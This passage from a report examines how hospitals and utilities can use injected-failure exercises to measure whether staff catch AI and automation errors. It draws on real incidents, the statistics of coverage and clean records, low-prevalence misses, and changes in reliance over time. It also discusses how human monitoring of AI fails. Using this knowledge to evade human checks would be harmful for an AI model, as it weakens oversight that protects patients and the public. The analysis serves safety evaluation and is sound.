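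### Real failures as a check on the scenarios

Exercise designers choose failures they can imagine, so real incidents are a useful test of their choices. One of the best-documented in healthcare involves the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the daily number of alerts at 24 American hospitals in four health systems rose by 43% at the start of the pandemic, although the hospitals had reduced their patient numbers by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled.

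Some of the rise was not an error, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker and more likely to set off an alert. The sudden change in patients may also have made the model less accurate. Nurses at Michigan Medicine were the first to notice, and the hospital paused the alerts after they reported that the number had become unmanageable. Piatek does not say how long this took. The study began with the nurses' complaints and measured the rise afterwards.

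The same model had a less visible problem before the pandemic. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. At the threshold the researchers used, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, missing about 1,700 of 2,552. Just 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Nurses can see that there are too many alerts, but no one on a ward can see how many should have sounded and didn't. A research team had to work that out from the patient records.

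The energy case is older and involved ordinary software instead of AI. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm. Nothing on the screens showed this, so operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Three major lines then failed after sagging into trees. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that servers had failed, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room understood that the alarms were not working. Telephone calls from outside the company about lost lines eventually alerted the operators. Soon after 4 pm the failures cascaded, and about 50 million people lost power.

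The regional coordinator might have warned FirstEnergy, but its software for estimating the state of the grid had produced a bad solution that afternoon because of a missing line status. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on.

A second energy case resembles slow drift. The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri pumped water to a mountaintop reservoir at night and stopped automatically when sensors showed it was full. During 2005 the sensors came loose and began to read too low. Staff noticed a discrepancy, allowed a margin for it and postponed the repair, but they misjudged how fast it would grow. More than two months later, on 14 December, the pumps overfilled the reservoir, the wall gave way, and more than four billion litres of water ran down the mountain. The backup sensors did not help because they sat higher than the lowest point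 of the wall.

The water case involves tampering. In early 2000, pumps in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Queensland, stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Because the system was new, its operators first suspected faulty installation. A 2008 case study by Abrams and Weiss reports that an engineer who recorded the radio traffic found commands coming from a false pumping station. A former employee of the contractor that had installed the equipment was sending them. Establishing this took weeks, and the attacks continued until police caught him in April. By then, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage had escaped into parks and waterways.

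The table sets these incidents beside the published scenarios from earlier sections.

| Incident | How people noticed | How long it took | Closest published scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in sepsis alerts, 2020 | Nurses complained | Not published | The flood of false alarms in ANSSI's airport script |
| Sepsis cases the model missed, 2018-19 | Researchers compared scores with patient records | Until after the ten months they studied | None |
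| Dead alarms at FirstEnergy, 2003 | Telephone calls from outside | More than an hour | None |
| Loose sensors at Taum Sauk, 2005 | Staff saw a discrepancy | Found in the autumn, but not repaired before the breach in December | None |
| False commands at Maroochy, 2000 | An engineer recorded the radio traffic | Weeks | Valves and pumps that move by themselves in CISA's water package |

Designers have covered obvious failures better than hidden ones. In the two incidents with a close match, staff had too many alarms or equipment that visibly misbehaved. In the other three, the screen looked normal or nearly so. CISA's chlorine inject is the most similar to Taum Sauk because both involve a reading that may be false. In CISA's script, though, the reading triggers a safe shutdown, while at Taum Sauk it kept the pumps running.

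The FirstEnergy failure would be easy to turn into an inject. During a busy simulated shift, exercise controllers would stop the alarms without telling the operators, then trip a line. A participant playing IT support would know that a server had restarted but would have no instruction to tell the control room. The evaluator would record whether the operators asked why the alarms were quiet, and how long the line had been out when they asked.

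## Whether performance in exercises predicts performance in real incidents

If the operators in such an exercise notice the dead alarms within five minutes, their managers can expect the same crew to notice a real alarm failure about as quickly only if exercise results carry over to real events. Researchers have studied this carryover mostly for health emergencies such as bombings and epidemics, and none of the exercises in this section included a failing AI.

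There is plenty of evidence that participants feel better prepared after an exercise, little that they perform better in the next one, and very little that their organisation does better in a real event.

### What the reviews counted

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies published since 2015 on tabletops about emergencies with many casualties. Four tested people before and after an exercise, three compared groups that were not randomly assigned, and only one was a randomised trial. Two tested reliability, two combined numerical data with interviews or similar material, and one was descriptive. The table shows what the studies measured, and a study can count in several rows.

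| What researchers measured | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Satisfaction ratings | 10 |
| Learning | A knowledge test | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | Accuracy in sorting casualties by urgency | 8 |
| Behaviour at work afterwards | Using the skills in a real emergency | 2 |
| Results for the organisation | A hospital's readiness two years later | 3 |

Only one of the 13 studies followed staff into a real emergency. The other two studies of organisational results recorded changes such as new courses and revised plans. Prashanth and colleagues cite a broader review of 70 studies of medical tabletops, which also found mostly evidence on participants' reactions and learning.

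Public health agencies have no better evidence. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Chambers and colleagues wanted advice on design, so they excluded studies that reported only outcomes, but they too describe the effect of exercises on real emergencies as under-researched. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* adds that nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing exercises work.

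Official documents also contain little evidence from real events. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* maps public evidence on health security in Europe. Of 21 pairings of a document with a capability for exercising and learning, seven rested on a completed exercise and one on a real event.

### Doing better in the next exercise

The second claim should be the easiest to test, because organisers can hold another exercise, but participants may remember the answers to a repeated scenario, and a new one may be easier or harder. Only one of the 13 studies, the randomised trial with 83 paramedic students in Thailand, tested participants' knowledge again later, and it did so after one week. Prashanth and colleagues list the effect of repeated exercises as a question for future research.

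The best data on what teams do during an exercise come from INJECT, the open-source web platform Vykopal and colleagues used for their 25 exercises. It delivers the injects, simulates email and tools such as a firewall, and logs every action and message with a timestamp. It also records which milestones each team reaches. A milestone is a task the platform can check, such as blocking a malicious website.

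In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 23 teams (76 participants, mostly students) in the Czech Republic and Estonia. They rated the thinking in each team's emails on a six-step scale, from remembering a fact to creating something new, and compared it with the level the task required. Each additional step of mismatch, up to two, was associated with 35% lower odds of completing the task (95% confidence interval 10% to 52%).

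Mismatch explained only about 4% of the variation between successes and failures. A fifth of the cases had no email, mostly because the task was simple and needed none, but Borchers and colleagues scored these as the largest mismatch. The measure therefore partly reflects whether a team wrote any email.

Borchers and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a team completed a task, based on the wording of its emails and its logged actions. Given one completed and one missed task from teams left out of its training data, the model ranked the completed task higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it used messages and actions from the same stage of the same exercise, so it did not forecast how a team would do in a later exercise. It may also have learned which tasks were easy, and the researchers say future work should control for difficulty. Thirteen of the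 teams took part in four exercises over several weeks, but this analysis does not report whether they improved.

### How far different scorers agree

A score that depends on who gives it can predict little about performance in real incidents. *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring teams in two INJECT exercises. The two studies appear to use the same 23 teams, so they are not independent.

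Two instructors graded each team's emails from 0 to 2 on whether they were concise, suited the reader and used correct English. They disagreed on 10% of the grades, never by more than one point, and then settled on final grades. Two language models graded the same emails. Their root mean square error against the final grades was 1.10 points for GPT-4o and 0.71 for GPT-5.2. Random guessing would give about 1.15 if all three grades were equally common. The newer model's error was a third lower, so later models may come closer to the instructors, whose grades differed from each other by 0.32 on the same measure.

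Software that grouped teams by their logged behaviour seemed to do better. Teams in the same group differed by 0.62 points in their milestone scores, compared with 0.83 across all possible groupings. However, the software formed the groups using the same milestones from which a script calculated the scores, so the groups and scores were bound to agree to some extent.

The instructors' agreement shows that people can grade writing consistently, but a team could write clear, polite emails while blocking the wrong website. For an exercise with a failing AI, consistent grades would be useful only if they covered the decisions that protect patients or customers, such as when to stop following the AI's advice.

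### A bombing two months after two exercises

The best evidence on the third claim comes from Manchester, where a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert on 22 May 2017. The region's health services had held two exercises that March. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. Exercise Socrates ran in real time and simulated an attack on the airport with 187 casualties. Both used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals.

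Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their training higher on average than the other 50 did (3.6 against 3.1). This was the only significant difference among 18 comparisons of how the response had gone. The two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance (4.1 and 3.9) and to their organisation's coordination (both 4.3).

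These results support the claim that exercises make people feel better prepared, but not the claim that exercises make them perform better. The comparison could still have missed a benefit, because staff who had not taken part in an exercise worked beside colleagues who had, and under the same plan. One interviewee said the decision to use the plan that night depended on confidence gained from the Socrates exercise. Another had learned in that exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and believed this saved lives.

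Skryabina and colleagues' evidence consists entirely of what volunteers said about themselves and their employers several months later, although the researchers call it strong and objective. They did not compare patients' outcomes. The answers do suggest that the type of exercise matters. Nineteen of the 20 respondents who had attended only Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only the tabletop.

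### Why teams look better in exercises

People in an exercise know that something is about to go wrong. *Manchester Inquiry*, an article by the security association ASIS on the public inquiry, reports that police did not declare a major incident until nearly three hours after the bomb. The inquiry attributed the lack of preparation partly to a belief that such an attack would not happen there. Teams on INJECT, like the players in the AI tabletops, may be told at the start that their organisation is under attack, in which case their scores do not measure detection. Organisers of AI exercises could reduce this effect by running some sessions in which the AI works correctly throughout.

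Scenario designers know the answer, which can distort scores in both directions. Vykopal and colleagues found that exercises can stall when teams miss a step the designer thought obvious, and Švábenský and colleagues note that the instructor's expected procedure may not be the only correct one. A low score can therefore mean only that the team thought differently from the designer. Exercises are also likely to overstate a team's ability, since a designer who knows that the AI's dose is wrong will usually leave a clue that reveals it. In a real failure, there may be no clue, or it may be on a screen nobody opens. Testing the script on a colleague who does not know the fault would show how much the script reveals.

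Organisers also adjust the difficulty so that the session can finish. Prashanth and colleagues found that in six of the seven studies of exercises that trained team decisions, facilitators prompted participants when decisions slowed and changed the number of casualties, the resources or the time available. Vykopal and colleagues advise that an exercise may need revising if most teams do not reach its objectives. These adjustments make sense for teaching, but if organisers revise a scenario until most teams succeed, a high success rate is weak evidence of the teams' ability. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording the time of every prompt and scoring only what the team did before it.

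### Findings that nobody acts on

Poor performance in an exercise should predict poor performance in a real incident only if nobody fixes the cause. Between the Socrates exercise and the bombing, hospital staff corrected problems with supplying blood, and interviewees said this helped on the night of the attack. An earlier exercise in the same city had a different result.

Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre in May 2016. Firefighters arrived an hour and a half late, according to The Independent's *Mistakes from ‘disaster’ training exercise a year before bombing were not fixed*, and the police duty officer was overwhelmed. The Independent also reported that Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry into the bombing, called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response. Saunders concluded that the duty officer again had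 too much to do during the bombing a year later, although the officer denied being overwhelmed. The fire service again arrived too late to be of most help. ASIS reports that the inquiry found some agencies had no system to ensure that staff learned from exercises.

This is the clearest case here of an exercise predicting a real failure, but investigators identified it after the fact. Nobody has counted the exercise failures that never recurred in real incidents, so this case can't be used to estimate how often exercise failures do recur.

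Lessons from national exercises can also go unlearned. In 2016, a three-day British exercise called Cygnus found that the country was not sufficiently prepared for a severe influenza pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later heard that local government had not been told the lessons, according to Peters, in *Lloyd*. The inquiry's first report listed the failure to learn fully from past exercises among the main flaws in the country's preparations, according to REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute.

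*Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* covers 19 exercise reports with 357 recommendations, but only six of the reports named who should follow up each recommendation. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, on the World Health Organization's work from 2016 to 2019, describes carrying out recommendations as a persistent challenge and suggests including them in national plans and budgets. None of the sources here gives the share of recommendations that organisations carry out.

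Hospital committees that investigate real incidents do somewhat better. *Experience feedback committees* reports that 77% of 206 corrective actions had a named person responsible, though only 26% had a deadline. These figures do not show how many actions the hospitals completed. An organisation could check whether it completed its own actions by injecting the same kind of fault some months later in a different scenario.

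### Using exercise results as evidence

Many people who run exercises would say that predicting performance in real incidents is too much to ask of an exercise. They see exercises as a way to find gaps and introduce people who will have to work together, so a session in which much goes wrong has served its purpose. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa likewise valued finding priorities for improvement and building relations between sectors and countries. Prashanth and colleagues also argue that a short rehearsal of one procedure need not be shown to affect the response to a real disaster, and that disasters are in any case rare and their outcomes hard to trace to a single session.

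Exercises can be worth holding even if their results do not prove readiness, but practitioners do not always keep the two apart. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007), which drew on 31 tabletops with American health departments, lists assessing capabilities as one aim of such programmes, alongside training staff and building relationships. Chambers and colleagues found that most exercises had several aims, although their review advises choosing a main one. An exercise that compares organisations needs standard measures, while one that looks for gaps needs detail about a particular workplace. Strict scoring may also discourage openness, since some participants are uncomfortable making mistakes in front of certain colleagues.

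A hospital that uses an exercise as evidence about its AI should give failures more weight than successes, as it should with tabletops. The after-action report should state what participants knew beforehand, when facilitators helped, and which earlier findings the hospital has fixed and retested.

Mild AI failures happen often, unlike bombings, which makes it easier to test whether exercises predict real performance. If a ward takes 20 minutes in an exercise to notice that its risk scores have stopped updating, the hospital can use the system's logs and the first call to the IT desk to measure how long the same ward takes in the next real outage. Comparing the two times over several outages would show whether the exercise predicted the ward's real performance. None of the studies in these reviews could do this for a rare disaster.

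## What a set of injected failures can prove

After an injection exercise, a hospital knows how often its staff caught the injected failures. Its managers want to know how many failures staff will miss in a year of ordinary work. Calculating that requires three numbers, and exercises can supply only two.

### From coverage to a yearly rate

Let λ be the number of dangerous AI failures in a year, meaning those that would do harm if nobody stepped in. Coverage, c, is the probability that someone catches such a failure in time. The fallback then has to work, and r is the probability that it does. On average, staff catch λc failures a year and the fallback deals with λcr of them, so the rest get through:

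unhandled failures per year = λ − λcr = λ(1 − c·r)

The intensive-care physicians at Imperial College stopped 83% of unsafe doses, so c = 0.83. If the AI fails dangerously ten times a year and the fallback works nine times in ten, there are 10 × (1 − 0.83 × 0.9), or about 2.5, unhandled failures a year. Nobody notices about 1.7 of these, and in the other 0.8 somebody notices but the fallback fails. Festor and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 91% for the 83%. With c at 0.75, the total rises to about 3.3 a year, and with c at 0.91 it falls to about 1.8.

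The values of λ and r are assumptions, and the Imperial experiment provides no evidence for either. A hospital can estimate r by running a drill in which the AI is taken away, but no injection exercise can measure λ. Engineers therefore have to combine coverage with a separate estimate of how often faults occur, as Arlat and colleagues do for computers. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has published research that uses fault injection to estimate coverage for risk assessments of digital plant controls.

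To estimate λ, a hospital has to study the AI in use, for example by comparing its scores with patient records, as researchers did for the sepsis model in Michigan. Incident reports alone give too low a figure, because they mostly contain failures that somebody caught. If staff report every failure they catch, and they catch 83%, then eight reports a year imply nearly ten failures.

Coverage also needs a deadline. Arlat and colleagues treat it as a function of time, the probability that the system has dealt with a fault within a given period. FirstEnergy's operators eventually learned that their alarms had failed, but too late to prevent the blackout. Evaluators therefore have to decide before the exercise how quickly a fault must be dealt with.

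Small errors in the coverage c matter more as c approaches 1. Arlat and colleagues injected faults into Delta-4, a European design for a fault-tolerant computer network, by forcing pins on its chips to zero or one. In the best version, 4,019 injected faults produced an error and the network failed to tolerate 18 of them, for a coverage of 99.55%. On optimistic assumptions, the network would run about 2,000 times as long as a single computer before failing. But the confidence interval for coverage, 99.34% to 99.70%, allowed anything from 800 to 4,000 times, a fivefold range even after thousands of trials.

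### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose the staff catch every injected failure. If their true probability of missing one is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

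(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A team that misses 14% of failures would still get through 20 trials without a miss about one time in 20, so 20 clean trials cannot exclude a miss rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. For more than 30 clean trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication.

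Most exercises can't run nearly this many trials. Each physician at Imperial took about an hour and faced two unsafe recommendations. At that rate, 299 trials would need 150 physicians and 2,995 would need nearly 1,500. Carter and Woolson suggest that a pilot study can accept less certainty, since a larger study will follow. At 90% confidence, 20 clean trials put the limit at 11%, which may be enough to decide whether a tool is worth testing for longer.

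A record of normal operation has a similar limit. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if all we know about a system is that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance of it running for a further time t without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After one year without failure, the chance of another is 50%, and the chance of another five is one in six. Earlier evidence that the system is reliable, such as the maker's success with similar products, improves these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that for software such evidence is rarely strong enough to make much difference.

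In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an extreme case, aircraft controls that should have a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely and that a computer can test much faster than real time. An AI model that produces one schedule a day might qualify, so developers can sometimes establish a very low error rate for the model alone. They cannot do the same for the staff around it, because a nurse takes as long to make a judgement in a test as on the ward.

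### Why two trials on one physician count for less than two physicians

The formula for clean records assumes that trials are independent. Two trials on the same physician are not, because a physician who trusts software too readily will probably accept bad advice both times. Researchers therefore learn less from the second trial than they would from a trial on someone new.

The interval of 75% to 91% assumes 76 independent trials, but the trials came from 38 people. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, the 76 trials would count as about 51, and the interval would widen to 73% to 93%. If ρ were 1, they would count as 38, and the interval would be 71% to 95%. The correction matters more when a few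 people do many trials each. If four nurses each catch five failures, but each nurse would always have given the same result, the 20 catches count as only four, and a miss rate of 53% remains possible.

One trial can also affect how the same person performs in the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the visible checks, or code that plainly failed. When a hidden defect came straight after a plain failure, participants found and fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between them, they did so in 1 of 11. The groups are small and programming differs from nursing, but the result suggests that an injected failure puts people on guard for a short time. If so, an exercise with three injections in an hour would overstate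 coverage. A hospital with time for 20 trials learns more by testing 20 people once than by testing five people four times each.

### Injected faults and real faults

The formula for unhandled failures also assumes that staff catch real failures as often as injected ones. Arlat and colleagues recommend randomly sampling both the injected faults and the work the system is doing when they occur from what engineers expect in operation. The Imperial study did neither, since it used extreme doses and one patient at a time.

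Organisers can reduce this problem by measuring coverage separately for each class of failure, then weighting each result by how common that class is in practice. Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998) develop the statistics for this approach, called stratified sampling, in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*. The table gives an invented example for a hospital.

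| Class of failure | Share of real failures | Share that staff catch | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dose | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Plausible but wrong advice | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Alert that should have sounded | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| All failures | 100% | | 51.5% |

If the hospital injected only extreme doses, it would measure a coverage of 95%. With λ and r as before, it would then expect about 1.5 unhandled failures a year, whereas the weighted coverage gives about 5.4. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this error, because they would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

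Incident records are the obvious source for the shares in the second column but, as with estimating λ, they contain few failures that nobody noticed. If organisers draw their injections only from these records, they will test staff on mistakes that staff are good at catching. An audit in which a specialist checks randomly chosen AI outputs against the patient's later course or a laboratory test would add some of the missing cases.

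A new AI system has no incident records, so its first exercises must rely on guesses about how it will fail. A learned injector like the one in the grid tests can add to those guesses. But its results reflect what a clever attacker could achieve, so organisers should not average them with results from ordinary errors to estimate coverage.

### Wrong advice is common in experiments and rare at work

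In the clinical experiments, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong. An AI that failed this often would not stay in use for long. If a hospital's AI makes 10,000 recommendations a year and ten are dangerous, staff see one dangerous recommendation in every thousand. Psychologists have repeatedly found that when people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, they miss it more often if such targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the first experiment on this found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

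The most relevant evidence comes from a working hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists in Boston over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months after the last insertion, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, and on average they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

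The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would work against the result. A cleaner comparison is hardly possible, because radiologists would have noticed if the researchers had added enough cancers to the clinic's workload to reach even 10%, and a laboratory session with a realistic share of cancers would need thousands of normal mammograms.

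Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect for wrong AI advice at work. If misses rose as much as they did in Boston, by a factor of 2.5, the Imperial physicians' miss rate would go from 17% to about 43%. With λ and r as before, unhandled failures would rise from 2.5 to about 4.8 a year, well above the range implied by the confidence interval. The comparison is rough, since finding a cancer is a different task from rejecting a dose. Still, an automation experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* points the same way, since people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though fewer than when they did the work manually.

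Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed the effect as strongly as novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If Caruso and colleagues are right, staff who can spot a wrong dose in an exercise keep that ability at work but need more evidence before reporting one, while if Dewis and colleagues are right, some may not be paying attention.

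Caruso and colleagues also found reasons to expect a smaller effect at work than in the laboratory. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that journals may have published striking results more readily. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few workplaces give such feedback. On the other hand, in most of the experiments with rare targets, the targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, whereas a dangerous AI error may be much rarer.

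The Boston method is the best way to narrow this gap because it tests people who are doing ordinary work and do not expect a failure, but it is slow. The researchers inserted 50 cancers in nine months, so the same department would need four and a half years to collect 299. The inserted cancers had already raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3% to 1%, and inserting them faster would weaken the test by making the failures even less rare.

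There is only weak evidence that frequent injections also keep staff alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, only one of which worked. Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more targets but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not increase cancer detection compared with having two people read each mammogram.

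### Reliance changes with use

A physician who first uses an AI in a simulator may treat it differently after a year of daily use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, each comparing the results of decisions under two histories of use.

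| Effect | Comparison | Use in judging an AI-assisted system |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Help for the first time now, against never having help | Closest to what a one-day exercise measures |
| Habituation | Help all along, against help for the first time now | Shows whether users get better or worse with practice |
| Global | Help all along, against never having help | The immediate and habituation effects added together |
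| Skilling | Help until now and then none, against never having help | Shows whether the fallback weakens while the AI is in use |

Habituation could change coverage in either direction. Staff who grow used to good advice may stop checking it, which lowers coverage, or learn which kinds of advice to doubt, which raises it. They may also tire of false alerts and ignore the AI, avoiding its mistakes but losing its benefits. The skilling effect concerns r instead of c, and the colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway were attempts to measure something like it.

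To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning staff to one of four kinds of schedule. Some always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. A hospital introducing an AI ward by ward could use a simpler version, running the same injection on the same day in wards that have used the AI for a week, six months and a year. It should use different people each time, because the injection can change their trust in the AI. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make early mistakes relied on it less afterwards.

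### When the model changes

All of this assumes that the AI stays the same, and Wang and Baiocchi's method states that assumption explicitly. Suppliers update their models, and an update can change how often the AI fails, what its mistakes look like and how far staff trust it. In the Delta-4 tests, coverage rose from 85.0% to 90.3% between two versions of the communication software on the same hardware. The researchers had used the earlier results to correct the software, so an improvement was likely, but the old figure no longer described the system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired software is to run it for a long time without seeing a new fault.

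A better model does not always make the whole system safer. Suppose an update halves dangerous failures from ten a year to five, but the remaining failures are subtler and staff have come to trust the AI, so coverage falls from 0.83 to 0.55. If r stays at 0.9, about 2.5 failures a year still go unhandled, the same as before the update. The supplier's own tests would show only that the model fails half as often.

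After an update, a hospital or utility does not have to repeat everything. If the manual procedures and the staff are the same, earlier drills still give some evidence about r. Developers can run the old failure cases through the new model in minutes, without people, to see which mistakes it still makes. Staff then need a new exercise built around the new mistakes. The chlorine adviser in the invented tabletop exercise updated itself every night, so nobody could test a version before it changed. To keep its exercise results valid, a plant would have to freeze the model and update it on set dates.

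### What an organisation can claim

A single missed failure proves that the system can miss that failure, even if it passes every later trial. If an operator in a simulator accepts advice that blacks out the grid, the company has found a weakness, unless a flaw in the exercise caused the mistake. One miss does not show how common such misses are. For example, one miss in 20 independent trials is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence.

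A pass supports a much narrower statement. If 20 different nurses each catch the injected error in one trial, a hospital could say, "We are 95% confident that our nurses catch at least 86% of wrong doses like the ones we injected, when they use this version of the model and know they are in an exercise." A manager who shortens this to "our nurses catch the AI's mistakes" leaves out every condition that the four gaps concern. Twenty more clean trials of the same kind would raise the 86% to 93%, but the other conditions would still apply.

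A second check adds less coverage when both checkers tend to miss the same failures. Two nurses who each miss 17% of bad doses would both miss only about 3% if their mistakes were unrelated. But Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. A plausible wrong dose is likewise hard for every nurse to catch. To learn what the second check adds, organisers have to test the pair together on the same injected failures.

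Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the rest of the system so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. They cite British guidance from the early 1990s that barred nuclear engineers from assuming safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. A water utility could apply the same idea by setting a minimum chlorine dose that the AI cannot change. The operators' coverage would then matter less, and 20 or 30 trials might be enough to support the claim the utility needs to make.

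### Where live injection has to stop

Unannounced injections in ordinary work most closely resemble real failures, but they are acceptable only where missing one cannot hurt anyone. The Boston researchers used invented names and dates of birth, prevented the test readings from becoming official reports and got approval from the hospital's ethics board. The radiologists read screening mammograms in batches hours or days after the examination, so a test case did not delay emergency care. A hospital could do the same with an AI that reads routine scans by adding a fictitious patient whose cancer the AI appears to have missed.

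The method would be unsafe at the bedside. A false sepsis alert would take a nurse away from a real patient, and a wrong dose on a patient's chart could kill. In a control room, organisers could show false advice to an operator on shift only if something reliably stopped the operator's response from reaching the breakers or pumps. Even then, the distraction could delay the response to a real fault. Organisers therefore have to inject these failures in a simulator, where staff know they are being tested. Organisers can still make the failure rare by scheduling many uneventful sessions, and can use staff who have worked with the AI for different lengths of time.

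Staff also need to agree to unannounced tests in advance, without learning the dates, and be told afterwards what was false. Festor and colleagues told every physician at the end that the recommendations were invented, so that the experience would not affect their view of real AI systems. Staff who know that test failures may arrive at any time might check the AI more carefully. The coverage the hospital measures would then hold only while the tests continue.
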